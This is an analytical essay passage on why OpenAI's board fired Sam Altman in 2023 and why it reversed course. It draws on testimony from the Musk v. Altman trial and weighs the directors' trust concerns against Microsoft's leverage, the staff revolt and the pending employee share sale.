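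*Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026), an opinion essay for the progressive site Truthout, gives the fullest version of this argument. Scott compares two open letters from July 2026. One, which more than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed, called for wider use of AI models that anyone can download and modify. The other, organised by employees of leading AI companies and signed by more than 1,300 people, warned that those companies might be close to automating AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development. OpenAI, Google and Meta backed the first letter, while some of their own employees and executives signed the second, and neither letter questioned private ownership. Scott calls this apparent repeat of the conflict between accelerationists and doomers "primarily a dispute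 within AI's corporate and technical elite over the terms of expansion". He accepts that many signatories may be sincere and that their worries do not simply reduce to their employers' interests, but he thinks they could still end up writing the rules that are supposed to bind them.

Left coverage of the Musk trial was also impatient with both sides. Wachspress (2026), in *More and more, and everyone loses*, went to the Oakland courthouse to watch a "battle of the Bad Guys" and found more cameras than protesters. Roth (2026), in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, complained that reporters treated the case as a match between rivals and the public as bystanders who could start using AI or get left behind.

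### If anyone else had been in charge

Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho*, from April 2026, goes beyond calling the two sides alike, arguing that the AI industry will demand scale, speed and freedom from the public interest "no matter who wears the industry crown". The article responds to a long New Yorker profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which opens with Sutskever doubting that Altman should have his "finger on the button". In that opening, the motive for removing Altman is personal mistrust. Jacobin calls the profile comprehensive but argues that Altman's rise or fall is not the story that matters. By that reasoning, the board may have been right about Altman and still have done little for the public by removing him.

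On this structural view, a different chief executive or investor would not have helped for long, because either would have faced the same computing bills and the same rivals. The view is easy to confuse with two others. Someone who blames a dishonest executive expects a more honest one to run the company differently. Someone who blames particular investors, as much of the investor-power reading does, thinks the board would have won if Microsoft had not offered the staff jobs.

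The same fact can fit more than one of these accounts. Nguyen (2026), in the progressive magazine Mother Jones, highlighted the New Yorker's finding that Altman welcomed regulation in public while quietly lobbying against it. This makes Altman look two-faced, but a company facing expensive rules would be expected to do the same under almost any chief executive. We cannot distinguish between these explanations from the history of one chief executive.

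Anthropic is a better test of the structural claim, because its founders left OpenAI over the pace of development and then ran their own company. As the claim predicts, they went on to build some of the field's most advanced models, including one they considered too dangerous to release widely. But they held that model back, at least for a time. A company's leaders seem to have more influence over how it releases a dangerous model than over whether it builds one. If so, the board's choice of chief executive in 2023 mattered somewhat, but less than either side believed.

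Several writers drew a political lesson from the structural claim. Karen Hao, in *The Elon Musk v Sam Altman battle is a distraction*, argued that fixating on which of the two men is less trustworthy distracts from a far deeper problem with AI. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, added that chief executives benefit when the public discusses their moral character instead of regulating their companies. This lesson also counts against some left accounts of the ouster, because a story in which idealists lose to villains encourages people to hope for better idealists.

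### Did the public lose anything?

If the directors did fire Altman out of fear of a machine that will never exist, Malik's objection would have some force, since their victory would have given that fear more authority. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly finds that stories about existential risk are often disconnected from "people's material realities". A board watching for superintelligence might have ignored software that wrongly refuses insurance claims.

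But a board can be cautious because of mistaken beliefs about AGI and still do some good. According to Hao's reporting, which Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises, the board had found that Altman was not forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the protocols of OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board. Someone who fears biased parole decisions and someone who fears extinction both need a board that makes the company follow its own safety procedures and makes the chief executive tell the directors when it hasn't.

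The charge that the board was undemocratic is harder to answer. The public had no say in choosing the directors, who removed Altman without telling the public why. They behaved rather like Malik's select few. But their defeat did not make OpenAI any more democratic. Another unelected board took over, Microsoft gained an observer, and the new directors knew what had happened to the directors who fired Altman. The old board was a poor substitute for public control, but it was at least more willing than its replacement to act against the chief executive.

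This argument for keeping a flawed check rather than having none does not depend on believing that superintelligence is imminent. Fortune (2023) reported that Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry's claims about its chatbots, warned during the crisis that it was ominous for investors to overpower the board. Scott concedes that coordinated restraint "may indeed be necessary", though he distrusts the people proposing it. A critic who wants democratic control of AI can still regret losing a weak restraint before that control exists.

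The argument fails if the weak restraint was preventing a stronger one. Altman had spent 2023 telling audiences that the board could fire him, and a politician who believed him had one less reason to legislate. Scott sees a similar danger in government oversight that relies on the companies' own experts, which he says can become "a wall shielding Big Tech from public accountability". If the old board worked that way, its collapse exposed a false assurance, but the public would benefit only if lawmakers then replaced it with something stronger. Until they did, the public had no new power over OpenAI, which had lost directors prepared to dismiss its chief executive.

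## Why did the board dismiss Altman, according to those who did it?

The directors who removed Altman have since said, most fully under oath, that they did so mainly because they could no longer rely on what he told them. They thought he had hidden or misdescribed things, some of which concerned safety. But in the testimony reported from Musk's trial, none of them presented the dismissal as a decision about how fast OpenAI should sell its products, which is what most left writers had assumed.

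Lawyers in the case questioned Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati in depositions, which are interviews under oath before a trial. Parts of the depositions became public in January 2026, as Heath reported in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In May the jury watched recordings of Toner, McCauley and Murati, and Sutskever testified in person.

### What they said under oath

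Toner's account begins with Sutskever coming to her with serious concerns about Altman. She told the jury there was "no one single cause" and that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior", as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a fuller list, which covers Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, "his manipulation of board processes", and complaints about his management that two of his senior executives had brought to the directors.

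Her best-known example is the release of ChatGPT. Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, according to live trial coverage by Robertson and Lopatto (2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", and she concluded that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony alone would be weak evidence, but Toner has no such tie to Musk.

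McCauley joined the board in 2018, "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI, which she believed its founders had "structured to resist pressure from investors". She said the structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her "buckets of concerns" about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries of other senior leaders. She said his behaviour had caused repeated crises. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, reported her fear that lying was spreading through the company.

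McCauley came closer to the left reading than the other directors who dismissed Altman. She increasingly doubted that the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit company, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". But she identified the board's reliance on its chief executive for information as the weakness, and did not accuse any investor of overruling the board.

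Sutskever gave the most detailed evidence. In his deposition of 1 October 2025, part of which appears as the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* on the forum LessWrong, he said that the independent directors had asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. On the first page of the resulting 52-page memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He testified that he had considered termination the appropriate action. He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, as a disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He thought that Altman would "just find a way to make them disappear" if he learned of the discussions.

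Sutskever, the director who set the dismissal in motion, had been considering it for at least a year. It had not seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were, in his words, "not obviously friendly with Sam". For him, at least, the dismissal was therefore not a sudden reaction to a product launch or a research result. At the trial he connected the lying he accused Altman of to safety in general terms. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he testified that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe AGI.

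Murati was not a director, but most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from her. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her complaint about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She testified that he was sometimes deceptive with her and undermined her in her job. Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification after they dismissed him.

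### The GPT-4 Turbo review

Murati also gave the testimony that bears most directly on safety. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel separate from the board of directors, reviewed new models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the panel. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered, "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. She testified that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

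Sutskever put this episode in his memo, and OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned him about it in the deposition. He had believed Murati without speaking to Kwon, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He added that nothing he learned later had changed his view of the matter, but that the episode had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

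Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a stronger claim. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman gave false information, but contradicts the claim that there was no review. By her account, Altman misinformed her about the review, and it went ahead because she happened to ask somebody else.

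Eddy found the same weakness elsewhere in the memo. Sutskever had written that Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever got this from Murati, who got it from Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. In the memo, Sutskever had also suggested that the directors might want to talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether they had and recalled no discussion of following up. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

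The directors did not rely on the memo for everything. Toner knew firsthand that nobody had told her about ChatGPT. But they dismissed Altman partly on the basis of screenshots from one executive, passed on by a colleague who had wanted him gone for a year. They seem to have checked little of this material. A careful board might have made the same decision, but it would have been much better able to explain it.

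### Altman's answer and Musk's interest

Altman denied the charge. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury. When Molo asked, he agreed that he had heard people call him deceptive. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he blamed "misunderstandings" for his trouble with the directors and criticised how they had handled his removal. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said. His lawyers later complained in a filing, quoted in Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*, that Molo had made "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

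Altman's denial concerns his intentions, but the directors' main difficulty did not depend on them, because a board misled by accident knows as little as one that is lied to. Intent matters more for what the directors should have done next. If the problem was misunderstanding, they could have demanded written reports or direct access to staff before dismissing him. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour.

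All this testimony came out in a lawsuit brought by Musk, who owns xAI, a rival AI company. OpenAI dismissed his case as sour grapes and an attempt to slow it down. The judge remarked that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported. Musk's lawyers therefore had a reason to dwell on the ouster, because four former colleagues describing Altman as untruthful were useful to Musk regardless of how the dismissal related to his claims. The jury saw selected parts of long interviews, and Musk's lawyers had good reason to select the harshest.

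That is a good reason to suspect the selection, but a weaker reason to suspect the witnesses. Sutskever told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers. Musk's team unsuccessfully asked the judge to treat him as a hostile witness because of the stake. But he and Murati have both founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley have an interest in defending the decision that cost them their board seats. Everyone involved has an interest, but they don't all share the same one, and their accounts agree on the main point. The jury did not rule on that point because it decided the case on Musk's delay in suing.

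### The earlier record

The board's short statement of 17 November 2023 now looks like a fair summary of its reasons. The directors wrote that Altman's lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", which is roughly what Toner and McCauley later said under oath. But the directors did not elaborate, and other people supplied their own explanations. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written the following Monday, reports that Sutskever told a staff meeting the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Some employees took him to mean that OpenAI was moving too fast.

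Then Emmett Shear, on his first evening as interim chief executive, posted that the board had not removed Altman over any "specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that", but he didn't elaborate. The directors had trusted Shear enough to appoint him, but he had taken no part in their decision to remove Altman. Platformer judged that Shear's post and Lightcap's memo together all but exonerated Altman.

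In March 2024 OpenAI announced the result of the outside review that Altman and Taylor had promised, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out for a committee of the new board. Axios' *AI's destiny* reports that, according to OpenAI, the lawyers ruled out malfeasance, financial impropriety and disagreement about product safety as causes of the dismissal, leaving a breakdown in trust as the explanation. OpenAI published only a brief summary. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said in his deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

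Axios also quoted Murati objecting to press reports of her "pivotal role" in the ouster. She said the old board was trying to "scapegoat" her, and that she had given Altman her criticisms directly and shared them with directors only when they asked. That fits her later testimony, in which she stood by the criticisms and still opposed the dismissal.

Toner began explaining her decision publicly soon after the dismissal. In a May 2024 interview, reported in Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024), she said, "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She repeated some of this account in her testimony two years later, so Musk's lawyers were not the first to elicit it.

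For their New Yorker profile of April 2026, Farrow and Marantz obtained memos and notes by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The newsletter post *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, reproduces passages in which they write that neither collection contains a smoking gun. Altman allegedly offered the same job to two people, told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream, and was deceptive about safety requirements. They suggest that any one of these incidents might be shrugged off.

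They also found that when Altman became chief executive, he privately agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary. The directors were alarmed to learn this later, because it gave two of his colleagues something like the board's own power to remove him. Altman disputes that description, and Brockman called the arrangement informal. On a tense call after the dismissal, the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. "I can't change my personality," he replied, according to people on the call. He told the magazine that he didn't recall saying it.

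Farrow and Marantz also cast doubt on the law firm's review. Altman told them he believed that every director who joined after his return had been briefed on it orally. Someone with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", and some directors said that doubts about the review might make another investigation necessary. OpenAI's summary of the review would be weak evidence anyway, because the company released it after its own chief executive had won the dispute. But the people who lost the dispute agree with the summary that trust had broken down.

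### Lost trust or commercial speed?

Most of the November 2023 essays misidentified the directors' complaint. Pistor, Reich, and Acemoglu and Johnson all thought the directors objected to Altman's commercial ambitions. Gary Marcus came closer by starting from the board's word "candid", though he guessed that Altman had concealed some planned expansion. Lovely's January 2024 article in Jacobin was nearly right in putting the directors' mistrust of Altman first.

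The picture of two tribes that Roberts took from the Financial Times is also weak, because Sutskever, the supposed leader of the safety tribe, was not on the side of the other safety-minded directors. He said in his deposition that he had thought Toner's October 2023 article, which he remembered as praising Anthropic, was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI. At one point he had supported removing her from the board. His memo faulted Altman for taking no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, which is a complaint about weak management. Sutskever added in the deposition that Altman should have rejected Amodei's conditions outright, a view that if anything favours the people who stayed at OpenAI over those who left to build something safer.

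The evidence that the mission weighed on the other directors is stronger. Sutskever recalled that when executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this would be consistent with the mission. He also recalled that on the weekend after the dismissal the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was of a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI, and that Toner was the most supportive. OpenAI's lawyer used the merger talks to hint at another motive, asking about Toner's past connection with Open Philanthropy, a funder with personal ties to Anthropic's leaders. But the talks were extremely brief and began after the vote, so they are much better evidence of what these directors were prepared to sacrifice than of why they had dismissed Altman the day before.

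Farrow and Marantz's reporting supports the left reading more than the trial did, because two of their stories concern Microsoft. In one, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, and McCauley found out when an employee took her aside as she left and asked whether she knew about "the breach". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the Indian release among the red flags that led to the dismissal.

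The other story dates from OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft, when Amodei's first demand was to preserve the Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that neared AGI first. As the deal was closing, he found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Altman denied that it existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman doesn't remember this, and Amodei now runs a competitor. In their reported testimony, the directors do not include this episode among their reasons for dismissing Altman.

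If both accounts are accurate, an investor twice benefited in ways that weakened safety governance, and Altman twice failed to tell colleagues the truth about it. A left writer could argue from this that he was hiding commercial pressure. This is a stronger argument than any the essayists of 2023 had evidence for, but it explains only part of the directors' case. Nobody has suggested that an investor stood to profit from Altman promising two people the same job, and no witness is reported to have said why he left India out of his briefing.

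### Are honesty and safety separate reasons?

Shear and OpenAI's summary of the law firm's review both imply that the directors' loss of trust in Altman was separate from any disagreement about product safety, which would suggest that the public read safety into the affair. But directors who learn about a product from Twitter, or about a skipped review from an employee in passing, have had no chance to object. So even if no safety dispute led to the dismissal, the board could still have lost its means of supervising safety.

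OpenAI's outside directors were especially dependent on what they were told. Sutskever saw McCauley at OpenAI about as often as there were board meetings, and he believed that Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. Suppose, for example, that one release in ten skips its safety review. If the chief executive always reports this, directors who hear no such report can conclude that the latest release was reviewed. If the chief executive reports only half of the skipped reviews, directors who hear no report still face a chance of about 5 per cent that the latest release skipped its review. If the chief executive never reports them, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as before the meeting.

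In the Turbo episode, Murati could check what Altman told her because she worked alongside Kwon and could ask him. An outside director who heard the same assurance would probably have accepted it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's expert witness at $1,500 an hour, told the jury that a board could not accept a false statement about a safety review even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Molo's version of the facts was true, but his point also holds for Murati's version, because the directors would still need to rely on the next assurance.

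This argument goes too far if it treats every lie to a board as a safety matter because the board oversees safety. The word "safety" would then no longer distinguish one kind of lie from another. A good deal of Sutskever's memo concerned quarrels among executives that would trouble the directors of an ordinary company. Boards of ordinary companies dismiss chief executives they can't believe, and OpenAI's directors might have done the same if its products had been harmless.

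Concern about safety probably changed how much doubt about Altman the board would tolerate. McCauley linked her worry about oversight to stakes that were about to rise. Fortune (2025), citing Karen Hao's reporting, quotes Murati telling staff in 2023 that she didn't feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Her remark and Sutskever's about the "finger on the button" are both about whether to trust a particular person with a dangerous technology, so treating either as only about honesty or only about safety would be artificial.

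Either reason is easier to separate from commercial speed. Nothing in the directors' reported testimony suggests that they would still have dismissed Altman if he had released the same products on the same dates but told them about each one beforehand and answered their questions truthfully. The left essays imply that they would have. Step 2 of the left argument is that the board thought Altman was putting growth ahead of safety. It should instead be that the directors thought that with Altman in charge they would have no reliable way to find out whether he was doing so.

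## Who or what reversed the board's decision?

Altman returned because nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the directors came to believe they would. Two days after the reinstatement, Fortune (2023) similarly wrote that the threat of a brain drain had ended the coup and that Nadella's job guarantee had forced the board to give in. This explanation leaves open why the staff made the threat, and whether investors, employees or Altman deserve most of the credit for its success.

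Messages and testimony from Musk's lawsuit help answer both questions. They need careful reading, because Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits to support his claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its charitable purpose. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the court dismissed that claim too, without ruling on whether it was true.

### What changed after Sunday

On Sunday 19 November the directors rejected calls from venture investors, OpenAI's executives and Nadella to bring Altman back. Investors' displeasure alone had not been enough, but the directors gave in on Tuesday, after Microsoft's job offer and the staff letter.

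The staff revolt began before Microsoft offered employees anything, so Microsoft did not start it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, and a handful of other researchers had resigned by Friday night, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

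Toner, one of the three directors who held out longest, told the jury that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission (quoted in Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She testified that Microsoft's involvement made the staff's threats much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job. Although she has some reason to point to an outside force for a defeat that critics blame on the board's clumsiness, she was there, and her account fits the order of events.

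### Microsoft's leverage

Microsoft had no seat on the board and, in the words of its executive Michael Wetter, "zero voting rights", but it could veto some decisions. GeekWire cites an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that lists these as changes to the company's structure, payments to investors, and any merger or dissolution. They needed approval from a majority of investors, weighted by investment, and Microsoft had put in 85 per cent of the money.

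The decisions GeekWire lists as subject to Microsoft's veto include a merger but not the dismissal of the chief executive, so the veto could not save Altman directly. In the days after the dismissal, the directors explored combining OpenAI with Anthropic, which at first expressed "excitement", according to Sutskever's deposition as reported by Drew. If the 2019 terms still applied, Microsoft could have blocked the directors' most promising way of running OpenAI without Altman. The memo also supports Amodei's story that the Microsoft deal contained a veto over mergers, which Altman had denied.

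Microsoft's practical leverage was greater. Over three deals it had invested $13 billion, built OpenAI's supercomputers and obtained an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still sell its own. It could also place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," Sutskever told the judge, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

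Microsoft had used its money to influence OpenAI before. Murati said in her deposition that in 2022 Altman told her OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing. But in the reported testimony, no one said that Microsoft threatened to cut off computing or withhold payments in November 2023. Such a threat would have been risky because Microsoft had built its own AI products on OpenAI's models. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified at the trial that his company had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI".

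During the crisis, Satya Nadella did tell an interviewer that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI. "We have all the IP rights and all the capability", he said, adding that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". On the stand, according to The American Bazaar, he said he had been trying to reassure customers that their products would keep working. That is plausible, but any director who heard the interview would also have learned that Microsoft did not depend on OpenAI's survival.

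Microsoft's job offer was serious. By Saturday evening its lawyers had drawn up a new subsidiary, ready to register on Monday morning. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match the staff's pay and unvested equity. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged at the trial offering up to $29 billion. Even the lower figure is more than $32 million for each of about 770 employees, and nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

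Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He testified that he feared a mass exit to Google, Musk's xAI or a new company, and that Microsoft "wanted to hang on to the band". In his deposition he said hiring everyone "was definitely not my preferred thing". ABC7 News reported that Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters Nadella had been instrumental in the reinstatement.

Altman's messages from that Sunday suggest that Nadella was more involved in the bargaining than his denial implies. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 texts between Altman and Murati. In one, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree to some new arrangement, but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it didn't work and that it was time to prepare "plan b". If Altman reported this accurately, Nadella was helping to decide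 which terms were acceptable, even if he never demanded that Altman get his job back.

### What the right to dismiss was worth

In a 2024 podcast, Altman said that although the board could legally fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure". *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo played the clip to the jury. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him afterwards, Altman pointed out, also correctly, that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors.

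Suppose the directors score each outcome by how much it helps the mission. OpenAI with its staff and a chief executive the directors trust scores 100, and OpenAI with its staff and Altman scores 60. Those two scores are invented, but the third is based on the number of employees who signed the letter. If they all leave, 23 of 770 employees remain, or about 3 per cent, so that outcome scores 3.

If the directors see a 20 per cent chance of a mass exit, refusing to reinstate Altman is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 3, or about 81. Reinstating him is worth 60, so they should refuse. If they see an 80 per cent chance, refusing is worth only about 22, so they should take him back. The two choices are equal at a chance of about 41 per cent. Above that, the board still has the legal right to dismiss Altman, but using it leaves the mission worse off than if the board had not fired him.

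Microsoft's offer made a mass exit more likely, because staff could threaten to quit more convincingly when they had somewhere to go. It also made an exit worse for the mission. If the staff had scattered, research might have slowed down, which a director who feared AGI could have counted as a gain. Toner's remark that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with the mission makes most sense on the assumption that the staff would scatter. But Microsoft had the computers and a licence to the technology, so the staff could have continued the same work there under Altman, and no nonprofit would have had any say over it. If that outcome scores −20 instead of 3, the directors should give in once the chance of an exit passes 33 per cent.

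Their opinion of Altman matters even more. On the original scores, a director who thinks OpenAI under Altman is worth only 10 should refuse to bring him back unless a mass exit is at least 93 per cent likely. Late on Sunday the directors seemed to think something like this. Murati told Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi", though she was relaying their position during a fight and it may be exaggerated. Two days later they gave in, as the example predicts if Microsoft's offer and the letter had convinced them that the staff would really leave and carry on elsewhere.

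### The sale the staff were waiting for

The board fired Altman a few weeks before many employees expected to become rich. Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer for OpenAI stock. The Information reported that investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of it, and perhaps more, from employees and other holders. The price valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its valuation that April, according to HRKatha. Shared equally among OpenAI's 770 employees, $1 billion would have been about $1.3 million each, though former employees were also planning to sell.

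Equity was a large part of most employees' pay. Best of AI's *OpenAI employees really, really did not want to go work for Microsoft*, summarising reporting by Business Insider, gives base salaries that typically started at $300,000 and equity packages worth $2 million over four years, or $500,000 a year. But employees cannot spend equity in a private company until somebody buys it.

Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that by the day after the dismissal, three former employees who had planned to sell shares no longer expected the sale to happen, or thought it would be at a lower price. On Monday Fortune (2023) wrote that the buyers had not yet wired the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. Thrive was still preparing to buy, assuming it could lure him back, according to South China Morning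 Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

The planned sale of employee stock to Thrive gave the venture investors more influence than their talk of suing the board. They could not vote the directors out, but Thrive could decline to buy, and employees with stock to sell knew that. After Altman was reinstated, the sale resumed and staff got an extra month to take part.

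Microsoft and the venture investors wanted slightly different things. If Altman and the staff had moved to Microsoft, the other investors would have been left "holding the bag", as Fortune (2023) put it, so they needed Altman at OpenAI. Nadella told Bloomberg Television on Monday, "Irrespective of where Sam is, he's working with Microsoft." Accounts in which "the investors" beat the board treat these two positions as one.

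Some employees later admitted they had been thinking of the money. One said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, which relays the Business Insider interviews. A former employee called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft* adds, from the same interviews, that Microsoft had made only a verbal promise to match their pay, and that one employee doubted it would make up for their lost equity. These accounts come from only a few anonymous employees out of several hundred, but they are more believable than the slogans staff posted at the time because they don't flatter the speakers.

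### What the directors failed to prepare

Less than 24 hours before they fired Altman, the directors told Murati she would be interim chief executive. She warned Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Nobody had prepared the staff, and the directors then declined to explain themselves to the people who had to keep the company running.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that at one meeting Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the decision, resign or watch the executive team quit. Toner told the Journal that an OpenAI lawyer had also pressed her to reverse the decision, Fortune (2023) reported. On Sunday the directors said publicly that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they still gave no examples.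 In their letter the next day, staff complained that the board had failed to provide evidence for its allegations, according to PYMNTS. Emmett Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, said the way they had removed Altman had "seriously damaged our trust".

The board's worst miscalculation was about Murati. The directors had relied on her complaints in deciding to dismiss Altman and needed her to defend the decision, but she wanted them to justify it first. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". But the board had appointed Murati interim chief executive without making sure of her support. She was the first to sign the letter.

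The directors could also have waited until the share sale closed. In the LessWrong thread *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, one commenter was confused that they hadn't, since the sale was only weeks away. Another replied that the directors' coalition was too fragile to last that long and that Altman might have removed Toner first. Nobody in the thread claims inside knowledge. But Sutskever had feared that Altman would stop the directors' discussions if he heard of them, so they may well have thought waiting was riskier than acting quickly.

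Better preparation might have won over part of the staff, but not necessarily the executives, because the two people who knew the case against Altman best had both changed sides by Monday. Sutskever had written the memo. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots, and she told Altman that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons" he couldn't be chief executive.

### Who chose the new directors

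Microsoft's influence over safety governance was greatest at the end of the crisis, when Altman was negotiating who would replace the board that had fired him. On Tuesday 21 November he exchanged texts about candidates with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes a version of the texts that Musk's lawyers introduced, with most of the names restored.

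Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. He had suggested Bing Gordon, a games industry veteran, but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's board in March 2024.

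Microsoft did not always get its way. Smith called Larry Summers "mercurial" and thought he was too risky. Altman said he would accept Summers and asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with it". Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night. Summers got a board seat, and so did D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman.

Toberoff overstated Microsoft's role when he told reporters that a giant for-profit company was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, and OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones. But Altman probably wouldn't have asked whether Microsoft could live with the list if its answer didn't matter. And Microsoft, unlike a charity, has a reason to object to a candidate's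 ties to Google or Amazon.

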